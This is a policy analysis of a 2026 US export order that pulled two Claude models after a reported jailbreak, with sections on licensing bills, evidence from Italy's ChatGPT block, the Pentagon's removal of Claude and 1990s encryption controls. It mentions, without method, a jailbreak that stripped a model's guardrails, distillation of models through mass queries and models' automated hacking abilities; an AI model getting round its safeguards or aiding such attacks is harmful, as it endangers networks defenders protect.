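Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, like the one Nvidia received in 2022. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order relied on two legal powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. The second lets the department require a licence where there is an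 unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using the power against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. A Fable user sends a request and gets an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on computers Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls so long as the customer received no underlying technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

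The department's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, selling access comes close to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, work backwards from a program to its source code. The comparison may understate the danger, since Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities through distillation. But distillation requires a huge number of queries, so it would justify limits on heavy or suspicious use more readily than a ban on every foreign customer.

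The procedure was also unusual. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order, and that an is-informed letter did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences. A foreign customer's request to use Fable could therefore have received more scrutiny within the government than the order that made the request necessary.

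Kessler also said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that assesses models. If Anthropic describes the centre's opinion correctly, it weakens his argument, though even a strong safeguard can be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model.

A company that receives such a letter has few ways to fight it. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies in court, so a challenger has to show a more basic fault, such as a breach of the Constitution or a clear lack of authority. Legion LegalTech, an American Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers and that the shutdown was doing "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business (The Next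 Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). The order ended a week later, which made a ruling on its legality much less likely.

### Who objected, and why

Some opponents of regulation saw the order as a threat to every developer. The Star reported that the entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky wrote that any start-up making frontier models was now "at the mercy of the government". Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that holding back American technology would leave the country behind, since criminals do not care about export rules. Other prominent opponents of regulation, including Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen, sided with the government. Dean Ball accused them of intellectual dishonesty because they had fiercely attacked milder rules under President Biden.

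Supporters of regulation objected instead to how the government acted. Transformer said that truly dangerous models probably do need government oversight, but it called the order "the worst version" of a licensing system. Officials had no agreed threshold for danger and no formal testing process, and they acted after customers had begun to rely on the model. Safety advocates who wanted fair and published rules mostly said the same.

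On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, what would get the order lifted, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they believed the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies.

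The most specialised criticism came from people who defend computer networks for a living. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which had more than 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June and later passed 100. The signatories included the chief executive of the security firm Sophos, an Nvidia security researcher and the computer scientist Paul Vixie. They wrote that security teams need AI to find flaws in their own code before attackers do, that several other models could match what Amazon had reported, and that Chinese open models were only months behind. Not all of them favoured regulating AI. If the government did regulate it, they wanted four things:

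- Scientific evaluations developed with industry and academia.
- Rules made through a democratic process.
- Transparent and fair enforcement, with time to fix problems.
- No more restriction than public safety requires.

They said that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which seems to conflict with their claim that the order had taken "the best models" away from defenders. Stamos's explanation to Axios partly resolves this (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). He said that Fable could show that a flaw was exploitable, as other models can, but that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into complete automated attacks. If he is right, the jailbreak gave attackers little they did not already have, and the serious loss to defenders was Mythos 5, which the public never had.

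Politicians in allied countries were alarmed at how easily Washington could switch off a service they used. Nolan quoted the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe, who said that others can unplug infrastructure they control, and the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau, who called the shutdown a "wake-up call". Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said sovereignty was now more about "code than cannons". The European Commission was much milder in public, saying only that it was looking at the practical consequences. Some of the strongest statements came from people out of office, who did not have to negotiate with Washington for access.

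### The case for speed and secrecy

Defenders of the order can point out that a jailbreak may spread as fast as people can copy it, and that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people were using the model. If officials believe a flaw could help attackers break into banks or power companies, a public hearing would reveal to those attackers where to look. The developer also has a financial reason to call the flaw minor. Is-informed letters suit such a case because one department can send them in an afternoon without publicly explaining why.

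The administration had particular reasons to be impatient with Anthropic. Several sources told FOX Business that officials had warned the company to expect Fable's release to be the first test of a new executive order on AI security. They shared Sacks's complaint that Anthropic had advertised the dangers of Mythos but was now playing down a flaw. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that strongly opposes the administration's approach, concedes that the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same (Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

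These are good reasons for a short emergency halt, and if the NSA had told officials that the guardrails could be removed, waiting through the weekend would have been risky. They are weaker reasons for what followed. The press had the letter within days, and during the 18 days the order was in force, the public learned the government's reasons mainly from Sacks's posts and unnamed officials. The government can also write rules for an emergency power in advance. It had tested Fable in the weeks before its release, so it had time to agree with Anthropic on what would happen if somebody later broke the safeguards.

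### From one letter to de facto licensing

The government's caution extended beyond Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

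The GPT-5.6 delay is the best evidence that the June order was not simply revenge for the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI had signed the Pentagon deal that Anthropic refused, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit that month. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the delay to show that officials had not singled out Anthropic. But officials gave OpenAI a request before its launch, while they gave Anthropic an order with penalties attached after its own. Bad relations could still have made the treatment of Anthropic harsher.

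Under de facto licensing, developers need government consent to release a model even though no statute requires it. An administration official described something very close to this, telling Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path. But the executive order that created that path, signed ten days before Lutnick's letter, says it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

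According to Just Security, courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory scheme with no plausible statute behind it. A request backed by the implied threat of another order like June's is much harder to challenge, because a company that agrees to wait has no order to take to court. It also has no list of requirements to meet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that "nobody", including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval.

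### What could replace the letters

Two of the proposed remedies are voluntary arrangements with the White House, and three are bills in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. The table compares them with the June letter. "Court by default" means that the general law on agency decisions would allow a court challenge unless Congress ruled it out.

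| | Who may stop a model | On what evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| June letter | The commerce secretary | The government's own unpublished assessment | A lawsuit on narrow grounds |
| Voluntary testing framework | Nobody, formally | A classified test of hacking ability | None, because there is no formal decision |
| September accord | Nobody, formally | Checks by outside auditors | None |
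| FRONTIER Act | New regulator | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Court by default |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator, which must approve advanced models before release | Evaluations | Court by default |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator | Evaluations, with government staff inside the companies | Court by default |

The voluntary framework comes from the June executive order. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that security agencies design the classified test, and developers may ask whether an unreleased model counts as a frontier model under it. If the model counts, the government can have access to it for up to 30 days before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but refused to publish it. The Center for American Progress warned that under secret rules a president could give early access to political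 allies or hold back a competitor of a company he had invested in. The Center has no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

Trump and AI companies signed the accord on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Auditors might find a weakness before customers do, but the accord would not settle a dispute like the one in June, when the company and the government disagreed about how serious a known flaw was.

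One of the bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would openly create the licensing system that critics say already exists. Developers would at least know that they needed permission. But approval before release would probably not have prevented the June crisis, because the government had already tested Fable and, according to people close to Anthropic, raised no objection. Amazon found the jailbreak after the launch, so a regulator would also need clear powers over models already on sale.

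Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would restrict developers least, but it has no binding standards, so it might leave them guessing what counts as dangerous, which was a main complaint about Lutnick's letter. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, best suits what happened in June. Under it, government evaluators would already have been working inside Anthropic and could have tried Amazon's jailbreak themselves that Friday instead of arguing about it by phone. The SAFE AI Act is also the most intrusive of the three, since it would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow and would make developers liable when their models harm third parties without being instructed to.

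The Center for American Progress wants any new law to allow temporary restrictions, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn them. It wants these protections to apply whatever legal authority the government uses. This matters because a new regulator would not by itself stop a commerce secretary from sending another is-informed letter. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it now, the government would probably respond to the next flaw in a released model with the powers Lutnick used in June.

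## What bans cost and what they achieve

Industry groups say that bans harm innovation, and governments say that bans protect people. Both statements combine several claims that need different evidence. Harm could mean any of these:

- Users get less work done.
- Users spend time switching to another product or getting round the ban.
- The banned company loses customers and investors.
- Other companies stop selling to the government.

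Protection could mean that fewer people can use a risky product, or that the developer fixes what is wrong with it.

When users can easily switch to a rival, a ban harms them little but hurts the banned company more. Users who can evade the ban also lose less, but it protects them less. The best data on users come from Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT, which probably caused a modest loss of output. There is much less evidence that bans do lasting damage to a developer or drive other firms out of government work.

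### Italy's block as an experiment

Measuring how much AI helps people work is usually hard because those who choose to use it may already be more skilled or motivated than those who don't. Italy's block on ChatGPT largely avoided this problem. The data-protection authority acted over privacy concerns unrelated to Italian programmers' performance, and it cut off the whole country at once while people in neighbouring countries kept access. Researchers could therefore compare the change in Italians' output with the change elsewhere over the same days, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

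The data came from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub records the time of every change, and anyone can see the activity on public projects.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), published less than three weeks after the block began, reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Output here means only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. On an average day, about 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. These users' total activity did not change significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect. Programmers can easily put off a release for a few days, so some of the missing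 releases were probably only delayed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the dip happened because people were looking for ways round the block. Many Italians did look for them. On the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs, which make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher on a 100-point scale than the researchers estimated they would have been without it. Over the week, about 9% more people than expected used Tor bridges, which are hard-to-detect entry points to an anonymity network. But nothing links these searches to the programmers who delayed their releases.

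The two economists replaced this paper a year later with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which dropped the 50% headline. They found no significant change in the overall quantity or quality of output, although Italians resolved fewer of the problems reported in their projects. Less experienced programmers did more work for a couple of days. The economists suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing these programmers down by giving them code with errors they could not easily spot, and cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong. They also say that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

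In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed developers for much longer and reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They measured productivity by counting new projects, code changes and proposals to add code to a project.

| Study | Users | Period | Output during the block | Effect by experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 in Italy, Austria and France | Main comparison: two working days before and two after it began | Releases down by about half among users with a listed organisation | Fall mainly among accounts opened before 2016 and users with few followers |
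| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after it began | No significant overall change | Newer users about 10% more likely to be active for two working days |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Down 6.4% | Newest users down 15.2%, others not significantly changed |

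Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to study software development, which goes through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. The criticism is fair, but it does not explain why the papers disagree about beginners. Their weekly estimates show the largest fall in output, about 8%, in the first week of the block, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found beginners more active. The papers' different definitions of a beginner may matter more. In the 2024 paper, a less experienced user is anyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, about half the sample, while *Beyond Code* counts only the newest quarter of users as novices.

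The 6.4% is also an average across weeks with different results. In the second and third weeks of the block, the gap between Italy and the other countries was small enough to be due to chance. A modest loss of output is still the most likely result, because *Beyond Code* covers the most users and the longest period. It also found that novices had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned.

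Few Italians seem to have switched to another AI tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, but according to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard didn't launch in Europe until July 2023 and Claude didn't until May 2024. GitHub Copilot, which completes code, did stay available. If many people had switched to it, output should have fallen less in the programming languages it supported. Output fell by about 5% in those languages and 8.5% in the others, but this difference is too small to be good evidence of switching.

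### How far the Italian result applies today

In early 2023, programmers asked ChatGPT questions and copied what they found useful. LightSource reported that developers and large companies now use products such as Anthropic's Claude Code to automate parts of software development. Losing all such tools today would therefore probably reduce output by much more than 6%.

Losing access to only one AI developer might cost a business less, because a business that can no longer use Claude can buy a competing model from OpenAI or Google. Its main expense would be rewriting instructions, repeating tests and retraining staff for the new model. The Italian studies cannot measure that expense because Italians had so few alternatives to switch to.

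The June export order on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would be a poor natural experiment because Anthropic shut off both models worldwide, leaving no country with access to serve as a comparison. The models had also been on sale for only three days, too short for most customers to depend on them. The removal of Claude from defence contractors' work would be more informative. If the companies shared their records, researchers could compare teams that had to give it up with similar teams at the same companies that did not.

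### What Anthropic said it would lose

When Anthropic sued in March, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, told the court that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon-related work were at risk. He said the government's actions could reduce the whole company's revenue that year by "multiple billions of dollars", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The larger estimate allowed for customers reading the government's orders as broadly as possible.

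Anthropic gave its customers a calmer message, writing in a public statement that the designation applied only to Claude's use "as a direct part of contracts with the Department of War". Both messages can be true, since a frightened customer may leave even if the law does not require it. But neither is a neutral estimate, because the company had an interest in describing the harm as large to a judge and small to a buyer.

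In the clearest loss in the court record, a partner that paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, more than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it, but these enquiries don't show that any of them cancelled a contract.

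### Why Anthropic's growth does not settle the matter

Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, then rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. The week before the filing, investors had put in $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported that this was higher than OpenAI's valuation.

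Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, which began a month after the designation, and by 47% in the third, when it reached $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). These figures imply revenue of about $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, which matches Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion*.

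This growth shows that the ban did not cripple Anthropic, but it could still have cost the company money. Demand for AI was rising fast anyway, so revenue has to be compared with what Anthropic would have earned without the ban. If the ban had cost it $3 billion by the end of September, that would be less than a tenth of the roughly $33 billion it took in, and the loss would not be visible from the total alone.

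The California court also suspended the broadest measures on 26 March, less than a month after they began. Rao had warned about what would happen if the measures stayed in force, so the later revenue does not disprove the warning.

A shortage of computing power could also hide losses. Particle News reported that demand had strained Anthropic's supply. When a company cannot serve everyone who wants its product, another customer can replace one who leaves, so revenue hardly changes until supply catches up with demand.

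The ban may have brought in some customers. On 28 February, the day after Trump and Hegseth announced their measures, Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's US rankings, according to LightSource. The timing suggests that publicity helped. But a free download earns little compared with a business contract, and one day's ranking does not show how many people kept using the app.

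Even at a high valuation, investors may have taken the risk into account, because they might have paid more without the dispute. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on AI companies should have expected the government to intervene.

In the autumn, Anthropic was still warning investors in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the February measures, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that customers might delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. These warnings are weak evidence that the losses have happened, because shareholders can sue over an omitted risk, which gives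 a company good reason to list every plausible one.

An economist could answer the question using Anthropic's sales records, by checking whether renewals and spending diverged after 27 February between customers with defence contracts and similar customers without them.

### What replacing Claude took

The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude, a little longer than its own deadline allowed. On 15 June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune. Moving the rest took until about the start of October, probably because staff moved the easy tasks first. But the two-thirds figure is the Pentagon's own count, and a "workflow" could be anything from drafting emails to analysing intelligence.

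New contracts made the Pentagon less dependent on one supplier, or less "single-threaded to one AI provider", as it put it. It could have signed those contracts without banning Claude, which would have avoided much of the expense.

The ban also disrupted civilian agencies. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, told teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees to find out what depended on Claude and what might replace it. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, whose March injunction cut the disruption short for civilian agencies.

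Taxpayers cannot work out what the change cost from dates and shares of workflows alone. An estimate would have to account for staff time, new licences, repeated security checks, delayed projects and whether the replacements do the job as well. The Pentagon could check the replacements' performance with the tests it normally gives each new Claude model, which compare the model's answers with those of earlier models and of people.

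### Did other companies change their plans?

The government did not dispute that defence contractors had begun to review their use of Claude before the March injunction, and that many wanted to stop using it. Trade associations told the California court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and said members had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts.

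This is good evidence that companies moved away from Anthropic. The evidence for the industry's larger claim, that companies will move away from the government, is mostly what the associations report about their members' fears. The rivals that expanded their Pentagon work are evidence against that claim, but they are also the firms best able to survive a dispute with the government, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a 30-person start-up would do.

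Procurement records could test the claim. If the associations are right, Pentagon tenders for AI should have attracted fewer bids after February 2026 than similar tenders for other technology, especially from first-time bidders. Prices should also have risen. But an increase in bids would not prove the associations wrong, because the war and growing military AI spending gave companies strong reasons to bid whatever they thought of the designation.

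### Whether the bans reduced the danger

Italy's block made ChatGPT harder to reach, but the searches for VPNs suggest that determined users could still use it. Evasion was a particular problem because the block was meant to protect privacy, and Italians who used ChatGPT through a VPN were still giving personal data to OpenAI.

The June order cut off access far more thoroughly, because a VPN is useless when the developer has switched the model off everywhere. But it may not have made attackers less dangerous, since Anthropic says that other public models could find the same software flaws. Independent researchers could check this by giving the same hacking tasks to Fable, with Amazon's jailbreak, and to its competitors. If the competitors performed as well as Fable, the order did little to reduce access to the dangerous ability.

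The Pentagon's ban protected its systems slowly, if Claude was a danger to them at all, because the removal took so long.

Bans have been better at getting developers to respond. Italy's authority lifted its block in late April 2023 after OpenAI answered its privacy concerns, Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote. But the authority had also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, and OpenAI could hardly have removed that data from an already trained model during four weeks of talks.

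Before the Commerce Department lifted the June order, it obtained security commitments from Anthropic, and the company built a new filter against the reported jailbreak. The filter is the most concrete safety improvement to follow any of these bans.

It is unclear how much the order contributed to the fix, since Anthropic had a commercial reason to fix the flaw anyway. If the old safeguards were as strong as Anthropic says, the new filter may have closed one gap without making Fable much safer overall. Comparing how quickly developers fix similar jailbreaks with and without an order would help separate the effect of government pressure from ordinary maintenance.

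The Pentagon did not get the change it wanted from Anthropic, which was still fighting the designation in court nine months later.

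## The encryption fight of the 1990s

The bans of 2026 are too recent to show how such controls end, but the outcome of an earlier American attempt to control software is known. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. From the late 1970s US officials tried to slow its spread, first by reviewing research papers and then by requiring export licences, and in 2000 they dropped most of the licensing requirements. Several groups that now defend Anthropic, including EFF, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology, opposed the government then too.

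### Reviewing mathematicians' papers

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had advanced cryptography largely to itself. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. In 1977 an engineering society received a letter warning that talks at its upcoming symposium on such work might break arms-export law. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The symposium went ahead, though faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers to secure legal backing from their universities. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, adds that the NSA's director denied trying to suppress research and that a Senate committee found Meyer had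 acted on his own.

Government agencies also applied pressure officially. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, an engineering professor in Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order within months, after protests. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation that publishing the results of two proposed research projects would harm national security. It suggested that the researchers ask the NSA for money instead, but the foundation funded both projects.

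The NSA feared that open publication would give foreign governments codes it could not break and alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used. It also worried about American codes, because some of the equipment still in use dated from soon after the Second World War.

A nine-member study group, which included Davida and the NSA's general counsel, looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when submitting them to a journal. An author who disliked the agency's answer could appeal to a committee, or ignore the answer and publish. Davida dissented, warning that a voluntary scheme could be a step towards a compulsory one.

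By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) found no apparent long-term chilling effect on research. But Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, wrote that mathematicians had been free from restraint "until now", and a law-review note, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, concluded that the review scheme had failed.

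The scheme's record is encouraging, but Wallerstein doubted that it would transfer easily to other sciences. Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewing agency understood the mathematics. Even so, the NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through.

### Why software counted as a munition

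Diffie and Landau (2005) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that officials turned to controlling products after failing to control research. Their account of how the controls rose and fell is the fullest, but it is not neutral. Whitfield Diffie helped invent public-key cryptography and supported a lawsuit against the controls, and both authors worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company.

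After the Second World War, armed forces and governments were almost the only buyers of encryption, so the State Department put it on the US Munitions List with weapons. It stayed there long after banks and other businesses began to need it. Sellers needed a separate licence for each export and had to name the final customer, which was difficult for companies that sold through dealers. Officials could refuse a licence even if the customer could easily buy an equivalent product elsewhere.

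The government tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength. Strength depends partly on the length of the key in bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In 1992 officials agreed to quickly approve products with 40-bit keys, which a personal computer could break in about a month. The government's own standard for unclassified data used 56 bits, and the 16 extra bits made it about 65,000 times harder to break. But strength was a poor way to separate the two uses, because a system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a military secret.

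The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States. Making separate versions for American and foreign customers was expensive, and the versions had to work together, so many companies sold the weaker one to everyone.

### What each side expected to lose

The intelligence agencies expected to lose information. A State Department official told the courts that wider encryption would help foreign targets "deny the United States Government access to information vital to national security interests". The official mentioned terrorists, drug smugglers and foreign armies. According to Diffie and Landau, even weak encryption could hamper interception, because the equipment has a fraction of a second to select a message for recording and cannot do so if most messages are scrambled.

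The FBI and other police agencies were more concerned about wiretaps and seized files. If they could not read criminals' messages even with legal authority, some investigations and prosecutions would be "significantly impaired", according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, argued for privacy in *Why I Wrote PGP* (1991). Officials once had to steam open private letters one at a time, which he compared to fishing with a hook and line. Computers could scan everyone's email for keywords, which he compared to driftnet fishing. He wanted people to encrypt all their email, however innocent, just as they put ordinary letters in envelopes, so that nobody would look suspicious for using encryption. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar argument about AI and purchased data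 in 2026.

Industry expected to lose sales because of export controls. Diffie and Landau write that the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. The controls could affect all of that business, but the number of sales lost because of weak security is hard to count. Companies also had a reason to keep their complaints quiet. Vendors told the National Research Council that they were effectively at the mercy of the officials who decided on their licences.

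### PGP and the Clipper chip

Zimmermann's program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It spread over the internet, and a federal grand jury in San Jose investigated him for more than a year before dropping the case without explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect the reason was that MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government had not tried to stop it. A prosecutor would have had to explain why Zimmermann had committed a crime by distributing a program that anyone could legally send abroad on paper.

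The Clipper chip was an attempt to offer the public strong encryption that the government could still decrypt. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that would encrypt calls and, if it sold well, could make wiretaps useless. On 16 April 1993 the White House proposed Clipper as an alternative, calling it "a voluntary program" (quoted in Association for Computing Machinery [ACM], 1994). The chip encrypted calls with an 80-bit key. Federal agencies held a copy of each key, split into two parts that they could combine for an authorised wiretap.

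The government adopted the standard in February 1994, although almost all the written comments it received opposed the plan. AT&T put the chip in its telephone, but few other companies wanted it.

After Clipper failed to give the government access to encryption keys, officials tried to get it through export licences. From 1997 a company could export 56-bit products fairly freely for two years if it promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover users' keys. The Commerce Department made a similar bargain in June 2026, when it lifted the export order on Claude in return for commitments that also covered Anthropic's future models.

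### Three lawsuits over source code

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that it runs. Three men went to court over whether the government could require a licence to publish source code. All three cases involved the odd distinction between code printed on paper and code stored on disk.

The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook containing encryption programs, because it was in the public domain, according to EFF's *Legal Cases* archive. But when he asked about a disk of source code from the book, the State Department (1995) ruled that the disk was a "defense article". In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided for the government, treating the matter as a policy question for the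 president or another branch. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after responsibility for most encryption exports had moved to the Commerce Department. In a later filing in the district court, the government objected that Karn wanted to sell the disk abroad "without regard to where it is going, to whom, and for what purpose".

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export the source code, a description of it in English, and his academic paper. It dropped its claim over the paper after he sued. On 6 May 1999, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, two of three Ninth Circuit judges held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, which means a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

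Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that code can also control a machine, but she refused to accept that "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" cancels the protection of the First Amendment. She then found three faults with the licensing:

- Officials could refuse permission on the vague ground of national security or foreign policy.
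- They could delay indefinitely by referring an application to the president.
- A rejected applicant could not go to court.

Fletcher stressed that the holding was narrow. The court did not say that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code. Judge T.G. Nelson, dissenting, argued that exporting encryption software is closer to conduct than to speech because most people want to use the software and have no interest in reading it.

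The victory did not last as a precedent. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the Department of Justice asked for a rehearing, and on 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed and withdrew the opinion. The rehearing never took place. The government persuaded the court that new export rules introduced in January 2000 had made the dispute moot.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained the controlled code. On 4 April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit overturned a ruling against him and held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code. His lawyer called the decision "a great day for programmers" in the ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court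 is Unanimous*. But the judges said national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it. They sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new export rules, so they never decided whether the old ones were lawful.

EFF says its challenges in the 1990s helped establish that "code is speech", which is fair for source code. But of these three cases, only Junger's produced an appeals-court ruling on the point that is still in force, and that ruling allows the government to argue for restrictions on security grounds.

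### The expert verdict of 1996

Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council for advice. The council appointed 16 experts, 13 of whom received security clearances. Opponents of the controls expected the experts to side with the administration because so many were former officials, but they concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm.

The committee held that encryption serves security as well as privacy, since encryption that protects a bank or the power grid from foreign spies also helps the police and the armed forces. It thought widespread use was inevitable in the long run and advised against any law forbidding encryption within the United States.

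The experts still wanted to keep some export controls, which they thought would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt. They recommended making 56-bit products easy to export, provided the seller gave the government full technical details. Stronger products could go to approved companies that agreed to supply decrypted information in response to a lawful request.

The committee members with clearances said that classified material was not essential to the general debate, and the committee wanted Congress and the executive branch to make policy after open public discussion. The unpublished letter that took two Claude models off the market in June 2026 falls well short of that standard.

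### Why the controls gave way

The administration first relaxed the rules in September 1998, allowing freer export of 56-bit products. By then many customers wanted 128-bit products. On 16 September 1999 Vice President Al Gore announced a much larger relaxation, and the rules of 14 January 2000 largely removed key length as a test of what companies could export. Most mass-market products needed only one government review. Officials kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and over products for national communications networks, the main targets of American interception.

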